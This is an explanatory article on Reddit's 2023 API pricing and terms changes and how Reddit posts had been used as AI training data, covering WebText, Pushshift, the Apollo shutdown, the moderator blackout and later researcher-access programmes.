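# Reddit's 2023 API Policy Change and the Use of Its Posts as AI Training Data

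## How Reddit posts reached language models before 2023

Reddit is an American discussion website where registered users post text and links, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. On 18 April 2023, the company announced that businesses would have to pay for large-scale access to this material and could not train AI models on it without permission. The announcement mainly concerned the makers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. By then, developers had been using Reddit posts to train AI for free for years, and many of them worked from copies that third parties had made and stored.

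How much control Reddit kept over copied posts depended on how they were copied. Some were copied through Reddit's own data interface, and others in general crawls of the web. Developers also used Reddit to find pages on other websites, collecting those that its users linked to.

### The site and its text

Steve Huffman and Alexis Ohanian founded Reddit in 2005. The site consists of subreddits, which are user-created forums that each cover one subject, such as r/science for research papers and r/gaming for video games. A user starts a thread by submitting a link, a picture or their own text. Others comment on the submission or reply to existing comments, so the thread branches into separate conversations. Users vote submissions and comments up or down. The balance of votes gives each post a score, which strongly affects how prominently the site displays it, and users accumulate "karma" from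 the votes on what they post. Unpaid moderators do most of the policing by setting each subreddit's rules and removing posts that break them.

In the 2010s, few other sources offered developers of dialogue systems nearly as many conversations as Reddit. *Conversational Contextual Cues* (2016), a Google paper by Al-Rfou, Pickett and colleagues, cited a survey of 56 dialogue datasets, of which only nine held more than 100,000 conversations. The Google team extracted 133 million from Reddit. Twitter's length limit cramped its conversations, and the popular Ubuntu chat logs mostly covered technical support, while Reddit had more than 300,000 subreddits. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey of the field, called the supply of Reddit dialogue "practically unbounded" and estimated it at about 3.2 billion turns.

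Each post also carries a date and a score. The date lets a developer end a corpus (a collection of training text) at a chosen month. The score is a free human judgement of quality, but a rough one, because people vote for jokes as readily as for good answers. Huffman, Reddit's chief executive in 2023, instead saw the value of the posts in their candour. Gordon (2023) reported in *Reddit will charge companies and organizations to access its data* that Huffman said the site held much "that you'd only ever say in therapy, or A.A., or never at all".

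### The free API and the archives

In 2008, Reddit opened a free API, an interface through which other programs could request its data. A developer's program could request the newest comments in a subreddit and receive a structured record of each one, containing its text, its author's username, the time, the score and the identifier of the post or comment it replied to. That identifier is especially useful for dialogue research because developers can use it to rebuild the whole tree of a thread without parsing web pages.

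Each request returns only a small batch of posts, so collecting all of Reddit this way is slow, and most researchers used data that someone else had collected. Pushshift, an independent archive, copied nearly all public posts and gave them out in bulk. Its comments also went into public tables on BigQuery, Google's cloud database service. Al-Rfou and colleagues used 2.1 billion comments from BigQuery, posted from 2007 to 2015, to train a neural network to pick the real reply to a message from a pool of random ones. The network also learned a separate numerical profile for each of the 400,000 most prolific users, all of whom had posted at least 922 comments, based on how they wrote and what they wrote about.

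Henderson, Budzianowski and colleagues at PolyAI, a London company that builds dialogue systems, set out their whole procedure in *A Repository of Conversational Datasets* (2019) so that others could repeat it. They started from the BigQuery tables for January 2015 to December 2018, which held 3.68 billion comments in 256 million threads. Their script treated every comment as a response and the chain of comments above it as the context. It discarded a pair if either the response or the comment it answered was longer than 128 characters, was shorter than 9, or read only "[deleted]" or "[removed]". The lower limit excluded replies such as "Thanks!", which has seven characters. According to Al-Rfou and colleagues, that was the most common Reddit comment of 2014, and users posted it 52,259 times.

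That left 727 million pairs of context and response, about one for every five comments. Processing took an hour and forty minutes on Google's cloud, with 409 parallel workers. PolyAI then tested models on choosing, from 100 candidate replies, the one that a Reddit user had actually written. Random guessing would succeed 1% of the time, and keyword matching succeeded about 27% of the time. The best ready-made language model, adjusted on 10,000 of the pairs, reached 47.7%, and PolyAI's own model, trained on the full set, reached 61.3%. A companion paper, *Training Neural Response Selection for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2019), used the same pairs to pretrain a model for narrower tasks, whose standard datasets contained about 15,000 to 23,000 turns of dialogue.

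PolyAI published its scripts but not the data. According to the 2018 survey, researchers could not redistribute most social media text, so each group had to assemble its own. The scripts got around this restriction by letting other groups rebuild PolyAI's corpus, but they worked only while the BigQuery tables remained available.

OpenAI also used Reddit posts to train models to summarize. Some Reddit users end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and an existing dataset contained about three million such posts. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI filtered these to 123,169 and trained models to imitate the users' summaries. It then hired people to choose the better of two summaries of the same post. A second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward when OpenAI trained the summarizing models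 further. In 61% of comparisons, judges preferred the summaries of a fairly small model trained this way to those the Reddit users had written. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the users.

This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard step in making chatbots, and researchers kept using the Reddit posts to test it. Google researchers trained models on the same filtered set for *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, published in September 2023, five months after Reddit's announcement.

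### Web crawls

Reddit threads are also ordinary web pages, and before 2023 anyone could read most of them without an account. Crawlers, which are programs that follow links from page to page and save what they find, could therefore collect them too. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, has saved billions of web pages with a crawler, and most large training corpora draw on it. A developer who downloads one of its snapshots gets any reddit.com pages it contains without dealing with Reddit.

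Crawled text is worse than what the API supplies. A saved page mixes comments with menus and buttons, contains only the comments that had loaded, and shows scores from the day of the crawl. Developers then filter the pages, and their filters tend to remove short or chatty ones. DeepMind, Google's sister company, scraped its own web corpus in 2020 for a model named Gopher. The Gopher paper, *Scaling Language Models* (2021), says that social media content can "lack context, coherence, or substance". DeepMind's filters removed every page of fewer than 50 words, which must have excluded many brief threads.

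Nobody outside the companies knows how much Reddit text reached language models through web crawls. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that, to train GPT-3, OpenAI took 41 monthly Common Crawl snapshots from 2016 to 2019 and filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text down to 570 gigabytes. The filtered text contained about 410 billion tokens (units of text that are, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word) and made up 60% of the training mix. The paper does not break the crawl down by website. DeepMind reports that the programming sites GitHub and Stack Overflow supplied 0.33% and 0.28% of the tokens in its own corpus, but it gives no figure for Reddit.

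### Linked pages: WebText

The best-known use of Reddit in language modelling drew on the web pages its users linked to, not the text of their posts. In 2019 OpenAI needed a large and varied corpus for GPT-2. Common Crawl was big enough, but *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) reported serious quality problems in it, and paying people to filter the web by hand would have cost too much. Reddit's users had in effect already been filtering it by sharing and voting on links.

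OpenAI therefore gathered all 45 million links to outside websites that had received at least 3 karma on Reddit. This threshold is low, because a submission starts with one point from its author. Radford and colleagues took a score of 3 as a sign that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". OpenAI downloaded the pages and extracted their text, then removed duplicates, everything from Wikipedia and all links newer than December 2017. The resulting dataset, WebText, contained slightly more than 8 million documents, totaling 40 gigabytes.

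WebText contains the pages that Reddit users linked to, not the posts themselves. If a user submitted a newspaper article to r/worldnews and a few people upvoted it, the article is in the corpus, but the submission's title and comments are not. Reddit had no rights in the article, and usually neither did the user who shared it. OpenAI took the links from Reddit and used its users' votes to choose among them.

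OpenAI soon expanded WebText with links posted on Reddit from January to October 2018. The enlarged version, which *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) calls WebText2, held 20.3 million documents. In GPT-3's training data, WebText2 accounted for under 4% of the available tokens but 22% of the training mix. GPT-3 was trained on the WebText2 data almost three times over, but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl data.

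OpenAI also used WebText to filter Common Crawl for GPT-3. It trained a classifier to distinguish pages in WebText and a few other trusted collections from raw Common Crawl pages, then gave every crawled page a score $s$ between 0 and 1. It kept or dropped each page at random, with higher-scoring pages more likely to be kept. The rule in the paper implies that a page was kept with probability $(2-s)^{-9}$, which is 100% for a score of 1, about 2.6% for 0.5 and about 0.2% for 0. Votes cast on Reddit before 2018 therefore helped determine which pages from the rest of the web went into GPT-3's training data.

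Other groups copied the idea. *The Pile* (2021), an openly downloadable corpus, includes OpenWebText2, a remake of WebText with links up to 2020. The remake's documentation, *WebText Background*, credits Reddit with "decentralized curation by design". DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* argues that a filter modelled on pages linked from Reddit could favour one demographic group and erase dialects that its members do not write. DeepMind instead filtered pages by simple rules on things like length and repetition. To compare the two approaches, it trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on 5 gigabytes of its own corpus and another on 5 gigabytes of an open replica of WebText. The model trained on DeepMind's corpus better predicted all three sets of test text. The trial was small and DeepMind had an interest in the result, but it is some evidence that Reddit's votes were convenient for filtering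 text but may not have been necessary.

### What the companies disclosed

In April 2023, Gordon wrote that Google and OpenAI had both said they used Reddit data to train their language models. "Reddit data" is a broad term, and the companies' own papers support narrower claims.

OpenAI had explained how it built WebText but did not release the corpus with GPT-2. It later released a subset through an update to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). For GPT-3, OpenAI listed five datasets: the filtered crawl, WebText2, two collections of books and Wikipedia. None of these is a collection of Reddit posts, so posts would have entered that model mainly through the crawl. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published a month before Reddit's announcement, mentions only "publicly available data (such as internet data)" and data licensed from third parties. OpenAI withheld further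 details about how it built the dataset, citing competition and safety. The report also shows GPT-4 explaining a joke picture from Reddit's r/hmmm.

Google's researchers openly named Reddit as a source in 2016. By 2022, Google's descriptions of its dialogue model LaMDA and the much larger PaLM attributed half of each training mix to conversations from public forums or social media, without naming the sites. Meta named Reddit for longer. It trained its 2020 chatbot BlenderBot on about 1.5 billion Reddit comments from Pushshift, and its 2022 paper on the language model OPT lists Pushshift's Reddit data as a component. Meta's February 2023 paper on LLaMA lists no Reddit component. Two thirds of LLaMA's training mix was Common Crawl, and the paper doesn't give reddit.com's share of it.

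The public record is more complete for the older research models than for the commercial models that prompted Reddit to act. It is not detailed enough to show how many Reddit posts went into GPT-4's training data, or how they got there.

### Who owns a post

People who post on Reddit own the copyright in their posts, but they grant Reddit a licence under its User Agreement, which they accept when they open an account. The licence is worldwide, perpetual, irrevocable and royalty-free. It lets Reddit copy, adapt and distribute the posts and pass those rights on to other companies. Reddit can therefore sell access to text it does not own, and it owes the authors no share of what it charges.

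Users grant Reddit only a non-exclusive licence, so they can publish the same words elsewhere or allow anyone else to use them. Under US law, only the owner of a copyright or the holder of an exclusive right in it can sue for infringement. So when an outside company copies posts, the copyright claim ordinarily belongs to millions of separate, mostly pseudonymous authors, and Reddit has to find some other ground for objecting.

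The obvious way for Reddit to control the use of its data is by contract, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it. A developer who registers for the API accepts Reddit's terms, and Reddit can change those terms or cut off the developer's access. Someone who downloads a Common Crawl snapshot or a copy of an archive may never have agreed to anything with Reddit. Reddit also had no licence from the publishers of the pages in WebText.

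## What the 2023 terms, limits and prices changed

Reddit's 2023 changes all concerned its API, the only route by which Reddit text reached AI developers under a contract with Reddit. The company rewrote the terms developers had to accept, capped how fast they could request data for free and began charging for faster access. It made these changes piecemeal between April and July, and developers learned the price only a month before the charges began.

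### From the announcement to the first charges

On 18 April, Reddit offered a "new premium access point" to companies that wanted higher limits or broader rights to use its data, but gave no figures. Social Media Today quoted the company as saying it had opened the API to help developers "build great products for users and mods", and that this goal had not changed.

Huffman gave the AI explanation himself when he told *The New York Times* that Reddit did not need to give its data to "some of the largest companies in the world for free". OpenAI had trained GPT-3 mainly on web crawls and on pages that Reddit users linked to, so Engadget's *Reddit will charge companies for API access, citing AI training concerns* was wrong to go further and call API access "necessary to train LLMs".

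The new Data API Terms would take effect on 19 June, after what Quartz described as a 60-day notice period. For the first six weeks, developers could read the rules but could not work out what they would owe. On 31 May, Christian Selig, who had built Apollo, an iPhone app for reading Reddit, published the price Reddit had quoted him of $12,000 for 50 million requests. Charges would start on 1 July. In a farewell note still on the app's download page, *Apollo for Reddit*, Selig complains that he had only 30 days' notice.

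The rate limits also took effect on 1 July. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter et al., 2025), a study of what happened to the users of such apps, reports that a program could make 100 queries a minute for free if it identified itself through OAuth, a standard login system, and 10 if it did not. It also reports that apps could buy more calls at $0.24 per 1,000, the same rate Reddit had quoted to Selig.

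Reddit already had rate limits before the 2023 policy change. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* recorded the top 100 posts on Reddit's r/popular page every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023, and its researchers made only one request each time, partly to stay within the limits then in force. The new policy added metered charges for heavy use.

The last change, set for 5 July, restricted access to adult content through the API. According to Platformer's *Reddit goes dark*, Reddit cited a "stricter" regulatory environment but did not say which regulations it meant. Platformer thought the restriction would make little difference, because few third-party apps would remain to show such posts.

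### Whose permission AI training required

The Decoder's *Reddit ends its role as a free AI training data goldmine* reported that the earlier API rules had not mentioned machine learning. A developer who trained a model on API data then might have infringed copyright, but had not broken an explicit Reddit rule about training.

The 2023 terms forbade developers to use the API to violate the rights of third parties, and gave as an example training an AI model on user content "without the express permission of rightsholders". Section 2.4, which sets out what developers may do, also gives them no right to train a model on user content unless the rightsholders agree. *PETLP* (Oh, Vrakas and colleagues, 2025), a legal guide for researchers who work with social media data, reproduces that section.

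Users own their posts, so the clause, if read literally, requires consent from every author whose posts go into the training data. Nobody could collect that for the whole site, but a developer training a model on the posts of 50 consenting users could satisfy the clause without asking Reddit.

Reddit's other documents required Reddit's own permission for AI training. The Decoder found that the FAQ published with the new terms allowed training only if the company expressly agreed. The February 2025 version of Reddit's developer wiki, quoted by Oh and colleagues, prohibits building an AI model from Reddit content without Reddit's explicit consent and requires its approval for commercial use of any model trained on the data. By September 2024 a companion contract, the Developer Terms, prohibited training "without our permission" and covered crawling and caching as well as the API.

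The two requirements can be reconciled, because Reddit's licence from its users lets it consent in their place. Only Reddit can consent for all the posts at once, so a developer who wants them in bulk has to negotiate with it. The arrangement is still odd, because the 2023 clause treats unlicensed training as a wrong done to users, yet users have no say when Reddit grants a licence.

The Data API Terms are more likely to be enforceable as a contract than the User Agreement is against people who only visit the site. As Oh and colleagues point out, developers must click to accept the API terms, while Reddit applies its ban on scraping to anyone who opens a page, and whether such a ban is enforceable depends on whether visitors had adequate notice of it.

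In the European Union, a platform's terms may not bind every developer who accepts them. EU copyright law lets universities and other qualifying research organizations copy material for text and data mining, and Oh and colleagues argue that these organizations may do so for scientific research regardless of a platform's terms. Their argument relies partly on a 2024 Hamburg court ruling about LAION, a non-profit that had assembled a large image dataset for AI training. Companies have only a weaker exception, which would give little help to those whose training Huffman had complained about because a rightsholder can opt out with a machine-readable notice.

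### Who kept free access

Whether Reddit charged for use of its data depended mainly on whether the use was commercial. According to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit Follows Twitter’s Lead, Announces Paid Access To Data API* (2023), Reddit counted as commercial any service that earned revenue, directly or indirectly, from Reddit data or anything derived from it. Reddit's examples included search engines with advertising, apps with paid subscriptions and services that used the data to train models.

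Free access continued for:

- tools and bots that moderators use to run their subreddits;
- some non-commercial apps designed for blind users and others with disabilities, by agreement with Reddit;
- researchers with no commercial purpose, although Reddit might charge them the cost of supplying very large volumes;
- other apps that made no money and stayed below the rate limit.

Reddit calculated that 98% of apps would pay nothing, as Grantham-Philips reported in *Reddit CEO defiant as moderator strike shutters thousands of forums* (2023). That percentage counts every app equally, regardless of how many people use it, so a bot that tidies up one small subreddit counts the same as Apollo, which had about 900,000 daily users.

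Researchers could collect Reddit data more easily than they could share it. Christopher Slowe, Reddit's chief technology officer, wrote that the company was "not looking to inhibit academic research or make money from researchers". But the developer wiki forbids researchers to share the data or any model trained on it. Oh and colleagues describe a hypothetical doctoral student who wants 100,000 posts from r/politics, r/Conservative and r/democrats to train a small language model to recognize political leanings. At 100 posts a call, the student could in principle download them in ten minutes without paying. Publishing the trained model would require Reddit's permission, and if Reddit refused, the student could publish only the method and the results.

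### What Apollo would have paid

Apollo made 7 billion requests in the month before Selig published the price. At $12,000 per 50 million requests, that volume would cost $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year.

Selig also calculated the cost per user, and iMore's *Reddit wants to kill third-party Reddit apps* reproduced his figures. An app calls the API each time a user opens a thread, loads more comments or votes, and the average Apollo user generated 344 requests a day. Those requests would cost about $2.50 a month, more than double what Apollo charged its subscribers. Excluding free users would have greatly reduced the total bill, but Selig would still have lost money on each subscriber.

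A few smaller apps, including Narwhal and Relay, survived by charging their users. Apollo could also have raised its subscription price, but this was harder for its developer, Selig, because subscribers on annual plans had already paid the old price for up to a year of service. Apollo had about 50,000 paying subscribers, according to Platformer. Selig announced on 8 June that Apollo would close at the end of the month.

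Selig thought the price itself unreasonable and pointed out that Imgur, an image-hosting site, charged $166 for 50 million calls, about a seventieth of Reddit's rate. He also mentioned Twitter's higher price of $42,000 for 50 million tweets, but Reddit charged by the call, and one call can return many posts. This lowers the price per post much more for anyone copying posts in bulk than for an app, whose users want a few things at a time.

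### What an archive would have cost

Pushshift's archive up to 2019 held about 6.25 billion submissions and comments. Reddit's API returns at most 100 items per request, according to *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020) and *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025). If every request were full, copying the whole archive would take about 62.5 million requests.

At $0.24 per 1,000, those calls cost $15,000. Apollo's users made that many requests about every six and a half hours. The price per post was also far below Twitter's. Fetching 50 million Reddit posts, 100 at a time, would cost $120.

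A developer unwilling to pay could make the same calls in 434 days at the free rate of 100 a minute. Without a registered login, the rate is 10 a minute and the calls would take almost 12 years. Both figures assume that the program never pauses and that every reply is full. Actual collection is slower: *Muse-it* (2025), which describes a tool for studying discussions of music on Reddit, reports five to ten minutes for every 10,000 posts, though the limits would in theory allow that many in one minute.

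So the list price was no obstacle to a company training a large language model. Reddit's early data licences, by comparison, were worth more than $200 million over three years. A developer who paid for 62.5 million calls would not have gained permission to train a model, which Reddit negotiated separately and in private.

The $15,000 figure also depends on the API returning old posts on request, which it does poorly in practice. *Exploring usability of Reddit in data science and knowledge processing* (2021) suggested that researchers preferred Pushshift for this reason.

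It is less clear how far back the API reaches. Data collected from 18 current-affairs subreddits in June 2023 contained few posts more than about six months old, so Oh and colleagues infer that Reddit imposes a rolling six-month window. *Muse-it* describes a different limit, of 1,000 posts per query. That cap might explain much of the six-month pattern, since the newest 1,000 posts in a busy subreddit do not go back very far.

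NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an audit from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, also found that the same search returned different numbers of posts depending on the sort order, and that the API had no date-range filter. A program can still request an old post directly if it has the post's identifier, but a developer cannot rely on the API to return every post from a given year, such as 2015.

These weaknesses existed before the 2023 changes, but they mattered little until that spring, when Reddit cut off Pushshift, which had made up for them. The price therefore fell on apps, which make enormous numbers of small requests. AI developers who followed the rules were restricted by the contract and by the API's limited access to older Reddit content. Neither was much of an obstacle for developers who already had copies. The Decoder pointed out at the time that more than a decade of Reddit data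 was already available through Common Crawl.

### The blackout

On 12 June, moderators of thousands of subreddits made them private in protest, and so many closed at once that Reddit briefly crashed. Most planned to reopen after 48 hours, but Meyer (2023) reported that some, including r/music and r/videos, meant to stay closed longer. Nearly 9,000 of Reddit's more than 100,000 active subreddits took part that week, and over 4,000 were still closed that Friday. The moderators wanted lower charges so that the popular apps could continue. Many did their unpaid work on those apps, although Reddit said 93% of moderator actions took place on its own apps or the desktop site.

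Huffman told the Associated Press that the protest would change nothing "because we made a business decision that we're not negotiating on". Reddit warned that it would find new moderators for large communities that stayed closed, and it later replaced some moderators. It did not change the price, and Apollo and several other apps shut down on 30 June.

### Was AI the reason?

Huffman had justified the change by pointing to AI companies, but the protesters were angry about apps. Developers who suspected that AI was a pretext had some evidence. In April, Gordon reported one app developer's account of calls with Reddit's staff, who had attributed the charges to server costs and "the opportunity costs of users not using the official app". Outside apps did not show Reddit's advertisements, so Reddit earned nothing when someone read it on Apollo, though Selig could.

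By June, Huffman was making at least part of this argument too. He told interviewers that Reddit would no longer subsidize apps that competed with its own, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. He estimated the "pure infrastructure costs" of supporting the apps at about $10 million a year in an interview with the Associated Press. Earlier, in a question-and-answer session with users, he had said that apps like Apollo cost Reddit "tens of millions of dollars" a year.

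The gap between those figures matters because Selig estimated the bill for Apollo alone at $20 million, though Huffman disputed that estimate. If the infrastructure for all the apps cost $10 million, Reddit was charging well above cost. If the true cost was several times higher, perhaps because the larger figure included staff or lost advertising, the price might have been close to cost. Reddit said its price was in line with its costs but did not publish accounts that would settle the question.

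The price also looks high compared with what Reddit earned per user. At 344 requests a day, an average Apollo user would have cost Selig about $30 a year. Reddit's 2023 revenue was $804 million from 73.1 million daily users, or roughly $11 each. The comparison is inexact because Apollo users probably used Reddit more than most people and would have seen more advertisements. Still, the charge seems to have been more than Reddit was losing by letting them read elsewhere.

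Reddit was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It had filed to do so in 2021, paused when technology shares fell, and was widely expected to try again in late 2023. Luke Stein, a finance professor at Babson College, guessed that the company felt "strong pressure" to show investors it could make money from something besides advertising. Selling data to AI companies would provide that income, and moving users of third-party apps onto Reddit's own app would raise advertising revenue. Asked whether Reddit had become too focused on profit, Huffman said it would "continue to be profit-driven until profits arrive."

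The apps' closure probably brought in money. Waltenberger and colleagues followed 9,125 people who had posted in the subreddits of six outside apps, and assumed they used those apps. The number active on an average day fell by 22% between the four months before the June protests and the four months from August. The researchers attribute the whole fall to the shutdown, but some people in any such group would have drifted away anyway. Still, 331 of the 9,125 made their last comment on 30 June, compared with about six on a usual day, so the shutdown clearly drove many out.

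Overall activity on Reddit barely changed. In the ten subreddits most popular with users of third-party apps, about 127,000 people commented on an average day both before and after the changes. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that the app users who stayed were worth an extra $16 million to $18 million a year in advertising. This assumes that they moved to Reddit's own app or website and saw as many advertisements as everyone else.

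AI training was a poor explanation for the price. Reddit exempted moderators' tools and some accessibility apps, and it could have done the same for Apollo while banning training in its terms. The price was also a weak defence against AI companies, because it would have cost Apollo $20 million a year but an AI company only $15,000 for nearly everything posted before 2019. Platformer concluded in June that AI was "part of the story" but that Reddit had miscalculated by presenting the change as a defence against it, since most users cared far more about their apps than about whether ChatGPT had been trained on their posts.

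The new terms explicitly restricted AI training, and Reddit later sold the permission they required. Huffman had objected in April to companies "not returning any of that value to our users", but the new terms did not promise users a share of what Reddit would charge. A year later, when Reddit was a public company, he said of its data agreements, "This doesn't make or break Reddit", and did not expect them to become its largest business (Axios, *Reddit CEO*, 2024).

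## The Pushshift archive and researchers' access

Before 2023, people who wanted old Reddit posts in bulk usually got them from Pushshift, not from Reddit. Reddit stopped Pushshift from collecting new posts soon after the April announcement, but it could not recall the files that researchers and AI developers had already downloaded. Some researchers and developers still use those files.

### How the archive worked

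Pushshift began collecting Reddit data in 2015, and its archive also covered the years back to the site's start in 2005. Its programs continuously fetched new submissions and comments from Reddit's API, copied each one into a database and a search index, and periodically wrote the raw records to disk.

Pushshift published these records as monthly dumps, with one file for submissions and another for comments. Each line held a single post with the details that Reddit's API supplied, plus the time Pushshift fetched it. The record showed the post as it was at that time, so a comment that its author deleted a week later could remain in the dump.

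*The Pushshift Reddit Dataset*, by Jason Baumgartner of Pushshift and four academics, describes dumps of 651,778,198 submissions and 5,601,331,385 comments posted to almost 2.9 million subreddits between June 2005 and April 2019. The dumps took up several terabytes, and Zenodo, a research data repository, accepts at most 100 gigabytes, so the researchers could upload only a sample there.

Pushshift ran a search API for people who could not store terabytes of data, and it answered about 500 million requests a month. It could search the full text of every post and return up to 500 results at a time, five times Reddit's limit. It could also count posts by day or by subreddit, which Reddit's API could not do.

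Corpus builders mostly needed Pushshift's monthly dumps, because Reddit's API could not list every post from an old month. By April 2019, Reddit users were writing about five million comments a day, and Pushshift supplied each month's comments in one file.

Anyone could also download the dumps from Pushshift's website without a contract, and Pushshift asked only for a citation. A developer could therefore obtain nearly all of Reddit's public text without accepting Reddit's terms. The Allen Institute for AI later used Pushshift's copies for the Reddit part of its open corpus, Dolma.

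### The cut-off

In 2020, Baumgartner and colleagues described a "post-API age" in which Facebook and Twitter restricted researchers' access after privacy scandals. They listed Reddit among the platforms still open.

Three years later Reddit cut off Pushshift's access to its API. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a non-profit that defends the right to study technology companies, protested in an open letter to Huffman. According to the letter, Reddit had cut off access the previous week, "soon after" announcing its plans for the API. That was after 18 April and probably by 25 May, when Pushshift was already preparing a restricted service for moderators. The 25 May date comes from the instructions for that service, which include a sample login token that lasts 24 hours and expires on 26 May 2023.

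Reddit's stated reason was that Pushshift had broken its rules. Baker and Kadiyala (2026), in *A System for Dynamically Tracking Content Moderation on Reddit*, trace the closure to a dispute over violations of the Data API Terms and link it to Reddit's ban on distributing deleted content. Reagle, in *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion*, also lists Pushshift's slow handling of deletion requests among the "purported reasons". The 2023 version of the terms took effect only on 19 June, so Reddit was presumably relying on earlier rules. It could enforce them without going to court by no longer answering Pushshift's API requests.

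Pushshift's website closed to the public and later reopened only to moderators. Pushshift's *NCRI Reddit Access* requires users to certify that they moderate a subreddit and will use the data only to moderate, enforce Reddit's guidelines and keep community members safe. They may not sell or share the data or distribute anything derived from it. NCRI is the Network Contagion Research Institute, with which Baumgartner was affiliated.

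Moderators apply through a dedicated subreddit, r/pushshiftrequest. Reddit decides who qualifies and sends the approved usernames to Pushshift, which checks them at login. Baker and Kadiyala describe the access as limited to data from the subreddits a person moderates. But Pushshift tells applicants in its guide that they will have "the full dataset you had before". If the guide is right, Reddit left the archive largely intact and took control of who could read it.

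### The copies still in circulation

Reddit had no such control over the dumps on other people's computers. According to Oh and colleagues, vast archives of Reddit posts now circulate as torrents on sites such as Academic Torrents. People who download a torrent can also supply pieces of it to others without a central store, so the files remain available as long as a few people keep sharing them.

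People have also repackaged the dumps. Rawa and Sienkiewicz (2026) report in *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic* that one edition, which covered the top 20,000 subreddits up to December 2022, has since grown to 40,000. They used it to download 40 subreddits without handling the rest of the archive.

Other projects extend the record past the end of Pushshift's public files. Arctic Shift offers a searchable archive and tools for processing the dumps. Context7's *Arctic Shift*, an automated summary of the project's documentation, describes an archive of posts and comments going back to 2005 that is open to researchers, moderators and the public. Arctic Shift accepts removal requests and links to the separate request forms for Pushshift and another archive, PullPush. A user who wants a post removed from all three archives has to apply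 to each, and none of them can delete it from a torrent someone has already downloaded.

The Queensland University of Technology also maintains an archive, AusReddit, which collects posts from 593 subreddits that the university considers Australian. By its latest update in 2026, it held 6.7 million submissions and more than 131 million comments, according to Fleet's *Exploring AusReddit*. Outside researchers can use a national language-data service to search aggregate data derived from the collection up to January 2025.

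The torrents have a weak legal basis. They typically carry no licence, only a warning that the content "may be protected by copyright". That copyright belongs to the users who wrote the posts. Reddit's User Agreement also forbids third parties to redistribute Reddit's content, though the agreement may not bind people who never accepted it.

Reddit has a further argument under European law, which lets a company that invests substantially in assembling a database forbid others to extract a substantial part of it, even if the company doesn't own the individual items. Data protection law also treats Reddit posts as personal data even when they are public, so anyone who stores or shares them in bulk needs a lawful basis. Posts that reveal someone's health or politics need stronger safeguards. Oh and colleagues conclude that datasets "fundamental to research exist in legal limbo".

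The EU's exception for scientific research lets universities keep the copies they make under it to verify their results, but gives them no right to distribute those copies. It also covers only material to which they have lawful access, so a university that collects posts directly from Reddit has a stronger legal position than one that downloads someone else's unauthorized copy.

### What researchers could still collect

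Researchers could still use Reddit's own API for free, but they could not use it to rebuild the archive. The rolling six-month window that Oh and colleagues inferred from their June 2023 data matches the age at which Reddit closes posts to votes and comments.

A single collection can't show that the window rolls, because a fixed cut-off at the start of 2023 would have produced the same result. Either way, a researcher who began work that summer could not get a full record of an earlier year from the API.

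The API is much better at recording new posts. In one test, NetLab UFRJ collected more than 10,000 posts from a subreddit in two hours by recording them as users published them. It collected no posts from before the test began.

The loss of public access to Pushshift harms studies of moderation most, because researchers can rarely recover a comment's text after a moderator removes it. They need a copy made before the removal, which Pushshift used to provide to everybody. The Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, is a poor replacement. Baker and Kadiyala cite earlier work that found gaps of months to more than a year between its saved copies of even popular subreddits.

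Baker and Kadiyala wrote software that lets each research team collect its own Reddit data. The software follows chosen users or subreddits, saves their new posts, and rechecks each post at set intervals to see whether its score has changed or a moderator has removed it. In a three-day trial on 1,807 users, with checks due every 24 hours, the checks ran an average of 34 seconds off schedule. The software can also record a subreddit's moderators and its weekly active users, which Pushshift did not preserve.

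The system works on a much smaller scale than Pushshift did. It has to collect new posts and make all its repeat checks within Reddit's free rate limit. If it follows more people, it has to check them less often or record less about each one.

The software can't recover old posts either. Baker and Kadiyala write that Reddit's restrictions effectively destroyed the reproducibility of studies based on Pushshift. A team can repeat such a study's method on new posts, but it needs the original data to check the original result. Reddit's ban on sharing data will cause the same problem for studies done through the API.

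### Reddit for Researchers

In mid-2023, Reddit opened an online application through which moderators and researchers could request greater use of the API, though only moderators could request access to the Pushshift archive. About six months later, many researchers had still heard nothing, according to *Why Reddit’s decision to cut off researchers is bad for its business*, a Fast Company Middle East article by Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab and Brandi Geurkink, who ran the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. Cornell's own request went unanswered for months, until the lab found a personal contact at Reddit.

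Both authors were campaigning for access, so their account isn't neutral, but they were describing their own organizations' applications. They also reported that NodeXL, a data analysis tool cited in more than 2,200 academic studies, had very limited access to Reddit data. Researchers who needed old posts were relying on torrents, with no assurance that the files were complete or legal.

Reddit published its plans for a research programme on 9 May 2024. It is building the programme, Reddit for Researchers, with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to analyse private data without handing it over. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes the programme as open to academics for non-commercial work. OpenMined's tasks include creating "secure environments for research computation". Pushshift's users, by contrast, downloaded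 the posts and used them as they liked.

A later update, OpenMined's *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!*, reports that "dozens of researchers" were taking part, studying subjects such as political conversation, health information and the detection of AI-written text. OpenMined quotes two participants who praise the balance between privacy and access. It also planned an external review board, drawn from the research community, to decide on requests for data, so Reddit would no longer make all the decisions about who may study the platform.

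Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' science committee, thought the partnership promising but worried about independent access. In August 2024, she sent Huffman seven questions about who could obtain data and on what terms. She also asked Reddit to give qualified researchers prompt access to publicly visible data, as EU law requires of the largest platforms. The EU had not put Reddit in that category, so Reddit did not have to provide this access even in Europe.

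### Effects on published research

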